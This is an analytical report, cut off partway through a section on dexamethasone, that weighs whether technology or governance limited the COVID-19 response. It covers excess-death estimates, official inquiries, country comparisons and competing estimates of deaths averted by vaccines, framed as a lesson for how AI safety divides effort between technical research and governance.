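# COVID-19 as a test of whether technology or governance limits pandemic defense, and what it implies for AI safety

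## The pandemic in outline, and what a bottleneck is

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, emerged in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. It reached nearly every country within months and became the deadliest outbreak of a respiratory disease since the influenza of 1918. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year after the virus's genome was published, faster than for any earlier vaccine. But tests came late in many countries, official advice on masks changed slowly, and poor countries waited for doses that rich ones already had. This contrast has made the pandemic a test case for whether people die in emergencies because they lack tools or because they lack institutions able to use them. The answer matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because that field must also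 divide its money and people between technical research and work on rules and institutions.

### The course of the pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the China office of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, picked up a notice from Wuhan's health commission about cases of "viral pneumonia". WHO (2020) later published a day-by-day timeline. By 9 January Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus. The next day researchers posted its genome, the genetic sequence others could use to design tests and vaccines. On 13 January WHO published a first laboratory protocol for detecting the virus, and Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China. On 14 January WHO was still relaying a Chinese finding of "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". A week later its regional office said it was now very clear that at least some such transmission was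 occurring.

WHO's committee of outside experts split evenly on 23 January over whether to advise declaring an international emergency. Several members thought there was too little information for a decision that allowed no intermediate level of warning. China locked down Wuhan the same day. WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when 98 cases and no deaths had been reported in 18 countries outside China. A day later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), the United States declared its own emergency and suspended entry for most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days.

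As late as 24 February, the leaders of a joint WHO-China mission warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" to do what China had done. Italy imposed a national lockdown in the second week of March, and India, most of Europe and many American states followed by the end of the month. Lockdowns are a type of non-pharmaceutical intervention (NPI), a category that covers measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as distancing, school closures and masks. Governments had few other tools against the virus for the rest of 2020.

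Britain gave the first vaccine dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 55.9% of the world's population had received at least one dose a year later. The Delta variant, which spread more easily than earlier variants and killed more of the people it infected, drove a catastrophic wave in India in the second quarter of 2021. Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa reported in late November, spread faster still and infected many vaccinated people, but killed a smaller share of the people it infected. WHO declared the emergency over on 5 May 2023.

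### How many people died

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths for 2020 to 2023. WHO's *World health statistics 2026 a visual summary* (2026) reports that 22.1 million more people died over the same period than expected from past trends. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million of these excess deaths.

The larger figure measures excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without a pandemic. It doesn't depend on diagnosing COVID-19. An analyst fits a trend to deaths from the years before 2020, projects it forward, and subtracts the projection from the deaths that occurred. If 100 deaths were expected in a country and 140 occurred, the excess is 40, or 40%.

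A reported death, by contrast, generally requires a positive test. WHO's dashboard *COVID-19 deaths* includes only people with a confirmed infection, and some countries have stopped reporting to it or now report less often. Missing tests explain only part of the gap between reported and excess deaths. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that doctors have no agreed rule for when to attribute an infected person's death to the virus, and that political considerations appear to have lowered some official counts. Excess deaths also include people the virus killed indirectly, such as patients who could not get treatment for something else, and subtract deaths the pandemic prevented, for instance because roads were emptier. Where testing was reasonably good, the two counts are fairly close. For the United States in 2020, Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the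 Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* gives about 480,000 excess deaths and 350,000 confirmed ones.

Estimates of global excess deaths vary widely. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimate 14.83 million for 2020 and 2021 combined, with a 95% interval from 13.23 to 16.58 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, estimated 18.2 million for the same two years. IHME's figures are probably too high. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* compares four models and finds that IHME's estimate is the largest in nine of ten countries, while the other three are close together. It concludes that IHME is best regarded as an outlier.

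*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* counts only deaths from COVID-19 itself and estimates 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023. Its yearly figures reveal a weakness in the WHO total. It estimates 797,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2023, about a quarter of the 3.3 million excess deaths that WHO estimates for that year. WHO attributes the gap between excess and reported deaths in the later years largely to underreporting as testing declined. That explanation works only if COVID-19 killed far more than 797,000 people in 2023. Otherwise, much of the 2023 excess comes from other causes or from a baseline projected too far beyond 2019. The baseline problem affects the figures for 2020 and 2021 less.

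Even in Germany, which has excellent records, the estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the baseline. Msemburi and colleagues first calculated 195,000, then saw that their curve had followed a misleading dip in the 2019 data, refitted it with a straight line and got 122,000. Only 100 countries could supply monthly national data for the pandemic years, including 6 of the 47 in WHO's Africa region. For most of the rest, the team predicted deaths from variables such as test positivity and national income. Their estimate for India, 4.74 million, rests on records from 17 of 36 states and territories and could be as low as 3.31 million or as high as 6.45 million. Any claim about how many deaths a particular failure caused is subject to this kind of uncertainty.

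If many of the excess deaths were of frail people who would have died within a year or two anyway, deaths should have dipped below the expected level afterwards. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a dip in 34 countries and found a statistically significant one in only three: Greece, Latvia and Poland.

Despite this uncertainty, the differences between countries are clear. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *The World Mortality Dataset*, found that annual deaths rose by more than half in the worst-hit countries and fell by more than 5% in several others. Over 2020 and 2021, Peru had nearly twice the expected number of deaths, while WHO's Western Pacific region as a whole had almost no excess. Countries faced much the same virus, so something else limited how well they could protect people.

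### Two kinds of bottleneck

A technical bottleneck is a limit set by missing knowledge, tools or production methods. More willingness or better organisation would not remove it. For example, no laboratory, however well run, could build a specific test for the virus before anyone had sequenced it. A governance bottleneck is a limit set by decisions, rules, incentives, organisation or cooperation when the needed tool exists or could be made. For example, officials might forbid hospitals to use tests that are already in a warehouse.

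Most real delays are harder to sort. One example is a regulator waiting for trial data. A large vaccine trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then waits until enough of them have caught the disease to compare the groups. The wait is partly technical, because no minister can order those infections to arrive sooner. It also depends on policy, because the regulator chose how many infections to require and how many weeks to watch for side effects, and a government could have permitted trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Delays also have both kinds of cause when nobody has paid for a factory in advance. Installing the equipment, training the staff and getting the first batches through quality checks takes months, whatever anyone decides, but when those months begin depends on whether somebody was willing to pay for a plant whose vaccine might fail.

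This report therefore divides each delay into a technical part and a governance part. The baseline is the knowledge and tools available on 10 January 2020, the day the virus's genome was published. The technical part is the delay that would have remained if the people with power to act had made the best decision open to them, given what they knew at the time. The rest is the governance part. A decision counts as open only if some government took it, or informed people publicly urged it, at the time. Without that condition, the split would be biased toward governance every time, because one can always imagine a better decision in hindsight.

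The choice of starting date also affects the answer. If the analysis starts in 2010, a missing tool counts as a failure to fund research, so nearly every technical bottleneck becomes a governance one. Better technology can also remove governance bottlenecks. A single-dose vaccine that kept at room temperature would have demanded much less of weak health systems and prevented some failures of distribution. Other limits, such as a population's age, could not have been changed in 2020 by either technology or governance. Iran and Germany have populations of similar size, yet before the pandemic about 2.5 times as many people died each year in Germany, mainly because Germans are older.

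Among these limits, the binding constraint is the one whose loosening would have improved the outcome most if everything else had stayed the same. Finding it requires a counterfactual estimate, a modelled figure for what would have happened if one thing had been different. Holding everything else fixed is a strong assumption, as Watson and colleagues' study shows. They simulated the first year of vaccination as if there had been no vaccines, but kept transmission on the path it actually took, apart from the effects of immunity. Without vaccines, frightened governments would have closed more and citizens would have stayed home longer. The modellers say they did not try to adjust for this because nobody can predict it well. The simulation therefore isolates the effect of vaccines, but in a world that would probably not have existed.

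### Multiplying factors or a weakest factor

Even with perfect estimates, people could disagree about the binding constraint because they have different ideas of how the parts of a response combine. Suppose, for example, that vaccines could avert at most ten million deaths. (For scale, Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 or 19.8 million in the first year, depending on the death count used.) Three factors, each scored from 0 to 1, determine how many of those ten million deaths a country or the world averts. Speed scores 0.5, supply 0.8, and uptake, the share of people offered a vaccine who take it, 0.7.

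If the factors multiply, the vaccines avert

10 million × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 2.8 million deaths.

Raising any one score by 20% raises the product by 20%, to 3.36 million, so it makes sense to raise whichever is easiest. Gains compound, so raising all three by 20% averts about 4.84 million.

If only the weakest factor counts, the sum is

10 million × 0.5 = 5 million deaths.

A 20% gain in speed now averts another million deaths, while the same gain in supply or uptake averts none. This holds until speed reaches 0.7, when uptake limits the result just as much and raising speed alone averts no more deaths.

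Each picture fits some situations. Multiplying is right when each factor removes a share of what the others have left. For example, if half of the avertable deaths have already happened when the vaccine arrives, supply and uptake can affect only the other half. The weakest factor sets the result when a surplus of one factor cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose a town has doses for 80 of every 100 people, and 70 of every 100 are willing to be vaccinated. If the doses go to the willing, 70 people get vaccinated, and more doses would not raise that number. Multiplying would give 56, which is right only if the town distributes doses without regard to who wants them. A more realistic model might therefore multiply speed by the smaller of supply and uptake, which gives 3.5 million deaths averted.

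| Deaths averted (millions) | All factors multiply | Only the weakest counts | Speed × the smaller of supply and uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 2.80 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Speed 20% higher | 3.36 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Supply 20% higher | 3.36 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Uptake 20% higher | 3.36 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A single global score for vaccine supply can also mislead, because it averages countries with different bottlenecks. Watson and colleagues report that the poorer countries that relied on COVAX, the international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, were short of doses, and that uptake was weak in many countries because people hesitated. More doses would have saved lives in a country that had run out, but not in one that had plenty of doses and too few people willing to take them.

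The dispute over COVID-19 is thus partly about how the factors combine. If the weakest factor alone sets the limit, either technology or institutions can be the bottleneck, but not both. If the factors multiply, both sides can be right about how many lives were at stake, and the remaining question is which improvement would take the fewest resources.

There are three competing views of what limited the response to COVID-19. The first is that institutions were the constraint, because governments and agencies were slow to approve, buy, share or explain tools that existed or could have existed sooner. The second is that technology was the constraint, because no government had a good way out of the pandemic until vaccines arrived, and better administration could have saved only some of the people who died each month without them. The third is that trust, age and geography mattered most, which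 differed greatly between countries before the first case and which neither scientists nor officials could change in time.

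## The case that institutions were the constraint

Official inquiries have mostly favoured the view that institutions were the constraint. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, asked for an independent review of the international response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the review as co-chairs of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The Panel wrote in *COVID-19* (2021) that "leadership and competence have counted more than cash in pandemic responses." According to Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021), the Panel concluded that the pandemic was preventable, citing the low death tolls in several countries that acted as soon as WHO declared an emergency.

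A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* reached a similar verdict in September 2022. Its report, *The Lancet Commission on lessons for the future from the COVID-19 pandemic*, called the death toll "a massive global failure at multiple levels". It listed late notification of the first outbreak, slowness to accept that the virus spread through the air, and a lack of coordination between countries trying to suppress it. The journal's editorial on the findings, *COVID-19* (2022), described national governments as "too slow and too cautious". The commission also criticised the many people who rejected basic precautions, often under the influence of misinformation, a criticism that fits the view that trust was the constraint.

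The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, gives the most detailed account of a single country. Its first report, on preparedness (Module 1, July 2024), concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone Covid-19. Its second, on political decisions (Module 2, November 2025), sums up the response of the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast as "too little, too late".

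All three bodies argue that governance was the bottleneck. In early 2020 no government had a vaccine, and all had the same means of stopping the virus: testing, contact tracing, isolating the infected, restricting travel and telling everyone to keep apart. Yet death rates differed several-fold. The bodies conclude that the difference must have come from the decisions governments took and how well they carried them out.

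The second premise, about death rates, is the easiest to support. The Panel reproduces a chart of reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in the 50 days after each country's first death, adjusted for age. The rates vary so widely that the chart uses a scale that doubles at each step, from about 0.1 to 32. Because the rates are adjusted for age, the differences can't be explained by some countries having older populations. Counting from the first death compares countries at a similar stage of their epidemics. But the chart relies on reported deaths, so countries that tested little appear to have done better than they did.

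### A warning that few governments acted on

The Panel traces the failure to the years before 2020. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 panels and commissions wrote 16 reports on how to prepare for the next one, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. One commission proposed in 2016 that the world spend another $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. The Panel expected COVID-19 to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021, enough to fund that proposal for more than 2,000 years.

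The international alarm was also slow. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how countries report outbreaks, WHO must verify information step by step before it can declare an emergency. The Panel thought the Wuhan outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also thought WHO could have told countries to assume the virus was spreading between people until evidence showed otherwise, since respiratory viruses usually spread that way.

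The Panel's case rests more on what came after those eight days. On 30 January WHO's expert committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them, traced contacts and promoted distancing. Most governments did little until March. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" and gives two reasons: governments did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and "wait and see" seemed less damaging than acting against a danger of unknown size. The second reason is a problem of incentives. A minister who closes businesses in February loses political support at once, and if the measures work, voters never see the disaster that was averted.

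These governments could have acted early without the benefit of hindsight. Experts had publicly urged early action, and a minority of governments took it.

### Four governments in early 2020

South Korea had learned from an earlier coronavirus. In 2015, an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 185 people there and killed 38. The Panel puts the cost at $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion for the response. After the outbreak, the government gave health officials legal power to trace patients through phone and bank-card records. South Korea confirmed its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020, the same day Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people. It had a test in use within weeks.

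South Korea nearly failed to contain the virus. On 18 February officials in Daegu found an infected member of a large church whose congregation had been spreading it unnoticed. By the end of the month the country was finding more than 800 new cases a day. The government set out to test the whole church, opened drive-through testing sites and moved patients with mild illness into supervised dormitories, where they could not infect their families. By mid-March new cases had fallen below 100 a day without a national lockdown.

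Taiwan moved even sooner. On 31 December 2019, its disease-control agency emailed WHO to ask about the cases in Wuhan, and its inspectors began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Taiwan, which has 23 million people, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, also without a lockdown.

New Zealand started with an influenza plan that aimed to slow an epidemic rather than stop it. It barred foreign travellers arriving from mainland China on 3 February and found its first case on 28 February. By mid-March its advisers had seen from China's results that strict measures could reduce infections to almost nothing, and the government changed its aim to elimination. It closed the border to nearly all non-residents on 19 March. On 23 March, when the country had about 100 confirmed cases and no deaths, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a full lockdown from the 25th.

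Boris Johnson announced Britain's lockdown on the same day, after more than 300 people there had died. According to Hallett's *Module 2 Report*, scientific advisers to his government and the three devolved governments knew in the weeks before that China had far more serious cases than it was officially reporting and that the virus had left China. All four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population. It also became clear that the system for testing people and tracing their contacts could not cope with a pandemic. Hallett finds that the response should have sped up at this point but did not, and like the Panel, she calls this "a lost month".

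The government barely used its decision-making bodies. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says that in February the Cabinet did not meet over the school half-term break and Johnson did not chair a single meeting of Cobra, the government's emergency committee. Other departments believed that the health department had the situation under control. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports Hallett's finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, gave the prime minister's office a false impression of his department's ability to cope, and that its most senior civil servant, Chris Wormald, failed to correct it.

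The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* recounts that by 13 March it was clear Britain had several times more cases than officials had estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance and households with symptoms to stay at home, and a week later it imposed a compulsory lockdown. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the advisory measures had come sooner, when there were fewer cases. She cites a modelled estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. She accepts that by 23 March ministers could do nothing else, but "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice".

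By the end of 2020, Britain had reported more than 70,000 deaths, South Korea about 900 and New Zealand 25. Britain's deaths per capita were about 60 times South Korea's.

### How well the premises hold

Governments had the same knowledge in early 2020, but they did not have the same equipment or the same ability to act. In February WHO's head warned of delays of four to six months in the supply of masks and protective suits. By April 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies. Lockdowns also worked less well in poorer places. The Panel cites an analysis of more than 80 countries which found that restrictions on movement did not reduce cases where many people worked informally. A street trader without savings cannot stay at home for long. Differences in wealth do not undermine the comparison between Britain and South Korea, because both are rich, but they would undermine a comparison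 between Britain and Peru.

The virus also reached countries at different times, which weakens the New Zealand example in particular. New Zealand and Britain announced their lockdowns on the same day. New Zealand acted earlier only relative to its own epidemic, and it could do so partly because the virus arrived later and in fewer people. Its government deserves credit for changing its plan in time, but it had weeks of warning from Italy that Italy never had. Britain was less lucky because it had much more travel to and from the rest of Europe, and the virus was spreading there undetected while officials still looked for it mainly in travellers from Asia.

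Geography helped too. New Zealand and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is also mostly an island, and its government chose not to close its borders in March 2020. The Panel also lists Thailand and Vietnam among the countries that pursued aggressive containment. Both kept deaths very low in 2020 despite long land borders, including Vietnam's border with China.

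The Panel's choice of evidence is a more serious weakness. It reviewed 28 countries, which it picked partly by outcome to include the best, the worst and the middling. It then found that the successful ones had clear lines of authority, coordinated well and listened to scientists, while the unsuccessful ones "denied and delayed". Anyone who knows which countries did well will tend to see good organisation in them. As the Panel points out, the formal preparedness scores that experts gave countries before the pandemic did not predict which would do well. Its explanation is that the scores left out political leadership, trust and the ability to adapt quickly. That may be right, but if investigators judge leadership only after they know the death tolls, no outcome could count against the theory.

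The four parts of the United Kingdom allow a fairer test. In autumn 2020 they had the same scientific knowledge, similar health services and open borders with one another, but different governments made the rules. Hallett finds that Scotland answered local outbreaks quickly with strict local measures, had more gradual growth in cases and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. Wales was advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions, waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown, and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four from August to December. Northern Ireland's divided ministers let restrictions lapse for a week in which cases rose by 25%. Three or four cases are too few to settle the matter, and Scotland is more thinly populated than England, but the differences fit the institutional argument, and neither tools nor borders can explain much of them. They were also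 much smaller than the gap between Britain and South Korea. In December the faster-spreading Alpha variant drove up cases in all four.

There is also a dispute about which institution failed. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, said after Hallett's second report that the government's experts "advised us to do almost nothing", because they expected Britain to reach herd immunity by September. (Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks by itself.) The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Hallett partly agrees, finding that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak. If so, ministers were less to blame than her harshest phrases imply. Governance was still the main constraint, since other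 governments drew different conclusions from the same evidence. But the advisers erred partly because they had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread.

### Sweden and the critics of lockdown

Sweden is the strongest counterexample to the idea that good government means strict rules. It kept primary schools, shops and restaurants open in spring 2020 and relied mainly on advice, though it banned gatherings of more than 50 people and visits to care homes. By most estimates, its excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe and well below Britain's.

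Critics of lockdown conclude from this that compulsion adds little to advice, because frightened people stay at home without an order. They argue that lockdowns do large and certain harm through lost schooling, undiagnosed cancers, loneliness and unemployment, with the heaviest burden on the poor. Without a vaccine, they add, a lockdown only postpones infections until it ends. In October 2020 the epidemiologists and health researchers Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff therefore proposed in the Great Barrington Declaration that governments protect the old and the frail while letting everyone else live normally and acquire immunity through infection.

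Sweden's record looks less impressive next to its neighbours'. By the end of 2020 it had reported roughly ten times as many deaths per person as Norway, which had locked down early. The gap in excess deaths later narrowed because many of Norway's and Finland's came in 2022, and once those are included, the ranking can depend on the choice of baseline. Sweden's official commission of inquiry concluded in 2022 that relying on advice had been broadly right, but that the government should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. Swedes also changed their behaviour a great deal without orders, which supports the critics' point about voluntary caution but not the case for letting most people live normally.

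Protecting only the vulnerable was also difficult. Old people depend on carers, nurses and relatives, who catch the virus when it is widespread. The Panel says the huge wave of care-home deaths in many rich countries exposed profound flaws in how they protected and looked after the elderly.

Hallett concedes much of what the critics say about the harm lockdowns did. She writes that they "left lasting scars on society" and that governments should avoid them if at all possible. But she argues that by mid-March 2020 Britain had to choose between a lockdown and deaths on a scale that no government could accept, whereas a few weeks earlier it could have tried milder measures. The records of South Korea and Taiwan support this, since both had far fewer deaths than Sweden and also avoided a national lockdown in 2020. The case for institutions therefore depends on showing that early and competent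 action saved more lives, whether or not stricter rules did.

The critics' point that containment postponed deaths is harder to dismiss. Most of South Korea's COVID-19 deaths came in 2022, when Omicron got past its defences. Even so, it had reported only about 35,000 deaths by the time the emergency ended in May 2023, compared with the 227,000 that the BBC gives for Britain. Relative to population, South Korea's toll was about a fifth of Britain's, mainly because it had vaccinated most of its people before most of them caught the virus. Without a vaccine, South Korea and New Zealand would have had to hold the virus back indefinitely or suffer many of the deaths they had put off.

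## The case that technology was the constraint

The view that technology was the constraint starts from those postponed deaths. Keeping the virus out left people as vulnerable as they had been in January 2020, and before vaccines they could become immune only by catching the disease.

Suppose a country of five million people keeps the virus out completely and then reopens without a vaccine. If 70% of them catch it and 0.5% of those die, 17,500 people will die, whether the country reopens after one year or three. Better hospital treatment would lower that number somewhat. Testing, tracing and lockdowns mostly change when the deaths happen. A vaccine that everyone takes and that cuts the risk of death by 90% would reduce the deaths to 1,750.

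The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international foundation that funds vaccine development, is the most prominent advocate of putting speed first. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* argues that even the record 326 days was too slow, and cites a model in which vaccines within 100 days would have averted more than eight million deaths. CEPI also thinks speed would reduce some failures that look institutional. Rich countries got vaccines first because doses were scarce, and faster development would have ended the scarcity sooner.

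### New Zealand and Hong Kong

New Zealand and Hong Kong both kept the virus out for most of 2020 and 2021, so few people in either place had immunity from past infection. Omicron then spread widely in both. The main difference was how many of their older people were vaccinated.

When Delta reached New Zealand in August 2021, only 38% of eligible people had received a first dose, according to *Modelling Aotearoa New Zealand's COVID-19 protection framework*. The government failed to eliminate the outbreak but used restrictions to keep it small while it vaccinated people. *Improvements and Persisting Challenges in COVID-19 Response* dates the formal switch from elimination to suppression to late 2021. By the time Omicron was spreading widely, 95% of New Zealanders aged 60 and over had received two doses. Australia also vaccinated late but widely. *Assessing the impact of Australia’s mass vaccination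 campaigns* (Lin, Demirhan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the country's Omicron wave killed many people but would have killed far more without the vaccination campaign.

Hong Kong, with 7.4 million people, had reported only 213 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports that two-dose coverage had reached 80% among people aged 30 to 59 but only 18% among those aged 80 and over. Between 6 January and 21 March 2022, the city reported 5,906 deaths. Unvaccinated people aged 80 and over accounted for half of these deaths, although everyone in that age group, vaccinated or not, made up only about a twentieth of the population. Deaths peaked at 38 per million people a day, compared with 2.1 in New Zealand.

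By 21 May the wave had killed 9,148 people in Hong Kong, according to *Epidemiology of Infections with SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2 Variant* (Mefsin, Chen and colleagues, 2022). That is about one resident in 800. In under five months the city lost more than a third as many people per head as Britain did in the whole pandemic.

New Zealand is much less crowded than Hong Kong, so vaccines don't account for all of the difference. Within Hong Kong, Smith and colleagues calculate that unvaccinated people over 60 died at 21 times the rate of those with at least two doses. That ratio is probably too high, because the calculation appears to use each group's size in late March, after a rush for vaccines had shrunk the unvaccinated group. Mefsin and colleagues avoid this problem by following people with confirmed infections early in the wave. Among patients aged 65 to 79, 6.7% of those without a full first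 course of vaccine died, compared with 0.7% of those with one. Among patients over 80, the figures were 21.7% and 11.1%. These percentages are based on only 106 deaths, and frail people may have been both less likely to get vaccinated and more likely to die.

In Hong Kong's waves before Omicron, 24.9% of patients over 80 died. The risk for those without full vaccination was therefore almost as high in 2022 as at the start, even though Omicron had a reputation for being mild. Two years of successful containment had kept these people alive but had not lowered their risk of dying if infected.

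### Two estimates of the deaths averted

All global estimates of the deaths averted by vaccines come from models, because nobody can observe the pandemic without vaccines. For each of 185 countries and territories, excluding China, Watson and colleagues estimated how fast the virus must have spread each week to produce the deaths that occurred. They then simulated the epidemic without vaccines and counted the additional deaths. Using reported deaths, they estimated that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021 (95% interval 13.7 to 15.9 million). Using excess deaths, they estimated 19.8 million, or 63% of the COVID-19 deaths that the model predicts for that year without vaccines.

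In another run, vaccines protected the people who took them but did not slow the spread. They still averted 15.5 million of the 19.8 million deaths. Indirect protection averted the other 4.3 million, mainly because vaccinated people were less likely to infect others.

In July 2025 a team led by John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, published a much lower figure. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* gives the range as 1.4 to 4.0 million. Ioannidis's team did not simulate an epidemic. In outline, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the share who would later catch the virus, the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die) and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. For example, if a million old people get vaccinated, half later catch the virus, 2% of those would have died and the vaccine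 prevents 75% of such deaths, it averts

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.75 = 7,500 deaths.

The gap between the two estimates is larger than their totals show, because they cover different periods. Awesome Capital's *Study Suggests COVID Shots Saved Fewer Lives Compared With Prior Estimates* (2025) reports that 57% of the averted deaths in Ioannidis's estimate fell in the Omicron period. That leaves about 1.1 million before Omicron, roughly the year that Watson and colleagues modelled, and their totals for that year are 13 to 18 times as high. Because the inputs multiply, four that each differ by a factor of two would produce a sixteenfold difference, so the gap does not require an extreme disagreement about any one input.

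### Why the estimates differ

Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026) defend the higher figure in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*. (Two of them, Barnsley and Watson, also produced that figure.) They object that models like Ioannidis's cannot capture the effect of vaccines on transmission and do not use excess deaths. Both points are right, but they explain only part of the gap. Removing indirect protection would lower Watson and colleagues' estimate based on reported deaths to about 11 million, still ten times Ioannidis's figure, if the direct share is the same as in their other estimate.

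Most of the gap must therefore come from how many people would have caught the virus, how many of those would have died, and how well the vaccines worked. In EATG's *New study shows millions saved by COVID vaccination*, Ioannidis says early modellers overestimated the vaccines' effectiveness, took too little account of how quickly it waned, and used less credible fatality rates. The fatality rate matters more than waning, which can't explain much of the difference in the first year, when most vaccinated people had had their second dose only a few months earlier.

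The assumed infection fatality rate matters partly because it also changes the estimate of how many people had already been infected. If a country has had 10,000 COVID-19 deaths, a fatality rate of 1% implies a million infections, and a rate of 0.25% implies four million. At the lower rate, more people already have some immunity and the others are less likely to die if infected, so vaccines can avert fewer deaths. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 82% of the deaths averted in Ioannidis's estimate were among people vaccinated before their first infection.

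Ioannidis has argued since 2020 that fatality rates are low. Public Health Ontario (2020) summarises a review of 51 locations with a median of 0.27%. If that rate applied worldwide, it would be hard to reconcile with the death toll. It would mean about 17 million deaths if all of the roughly 6.4 billion people outside China had caught the virus once. WHO estimates 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, so more than eight in ten people would have had to catch the virus by the end of 2021, when Omicron had only just begun to spread. A median of selected places need not equal the world average, and the virus did not cause every excess death, but the true rate was probably higher.

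Watson and colleagues have the opposite problem in some countries. In their model, Iraq and Sudan ran out of people to infect before deaths reached the excess-death estimates. Either those estimates were too high or the virus killed a larger share of infected people there than the modellers assumed. Poor data affect both teams. According to Awesome Capital, Ioannidis and colleagues relied mostly on data from rich countries and acknowledged major uncertainty about India and China.

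The weakest part of the higher estimate is its assumption that behaviour would have been the same without vaccines. Many rich countries lifted their restrictions in 2021 because they had vaccinated most adults. In the simulation without vaccines, they lift them anyway, and 8 million more people die in high-income countries, which had only about 2.5 million excess deaths from the start of the pandemic to December 2021. Most governments would have closed again instead, so part of the benefit of vaccines in these countries was fewer restrictions rather than fewer deaths. For New Zealand, the same assumption understates the value of vaccines, because the simulated country keeps its strict controls and few people catch the virus.

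The economist David Paton distrusts the method behind both estimates. In UnHerd (2025) he calls the earlier totals implausibly high and the new one "not completely implausible", but argues that all the models assume vaccines save lives, so their results are bound to show some lives saved. That is true of the models, but the Hong Kong patients provide separate evidence. Those patients' death rates also contradict his claim that real-world data show no life-saving effect during Omicron, even among the most vulnerable.

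Other estimates suggest that the number of deaths vaccines averted lies between Ioannidis's estimate and that of Watson and colleagues. Benjamin and colleagues cite an analysis of reported cases by Sevilla and colleagues, which estimated 4.1 million deaths averted worldwide. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates more than 1.5 million in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021. That exceeds the 1.1 million that Ioannidis's figures imply for the whole world before Omicron, so his estimate is probably too low. Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million probably overstates how many more people would have died without vaccines.

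The strength of the case for technology depends on how many deaths vaccines prevented. If they prevented 63% of deaths in their first year, it is hard to name any other measure that could have done as much. If they prevented only 1.1 million, that was about a tenth of the deaths that would have occurred in 2021 without them, and differences between governments may have mattered more. On either figure, vaccines saved more than a million people, and Ioannidis finds that nearly 90% of the benefit went to those aged 60 and over. Vaccines were also good value. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that developing and delivering them through 2021 cost $79.4 billion, which is about $4,000 per death prevented on the highest estimate and about $70,000 on the lowest.

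### Dexamethasone

The cheapest technical gain of 2020 was a discovery about dexamethasone, a steroid that dampens inflammation and that doctors had used for about sixty years. At first, nobody knew whether it would help COVID-19 patients. WHO advised against giving steroids routinely because they had seemed to do harm in some other viral lung infections.

The RECOVERY trial, run by researchers at Oxford University, enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and reported its dexamethasone results on 16 June. It had randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to receive dexamethasone and 4,321 to receive usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, 29.3% of those who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 41.4% of those who did not. The drug therefore averted about one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. Among patients receiving oxygen without a ventilator, 23.3%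 of those given the drug died, compared with 26.2% of those given usual care. Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit and may have done worse.

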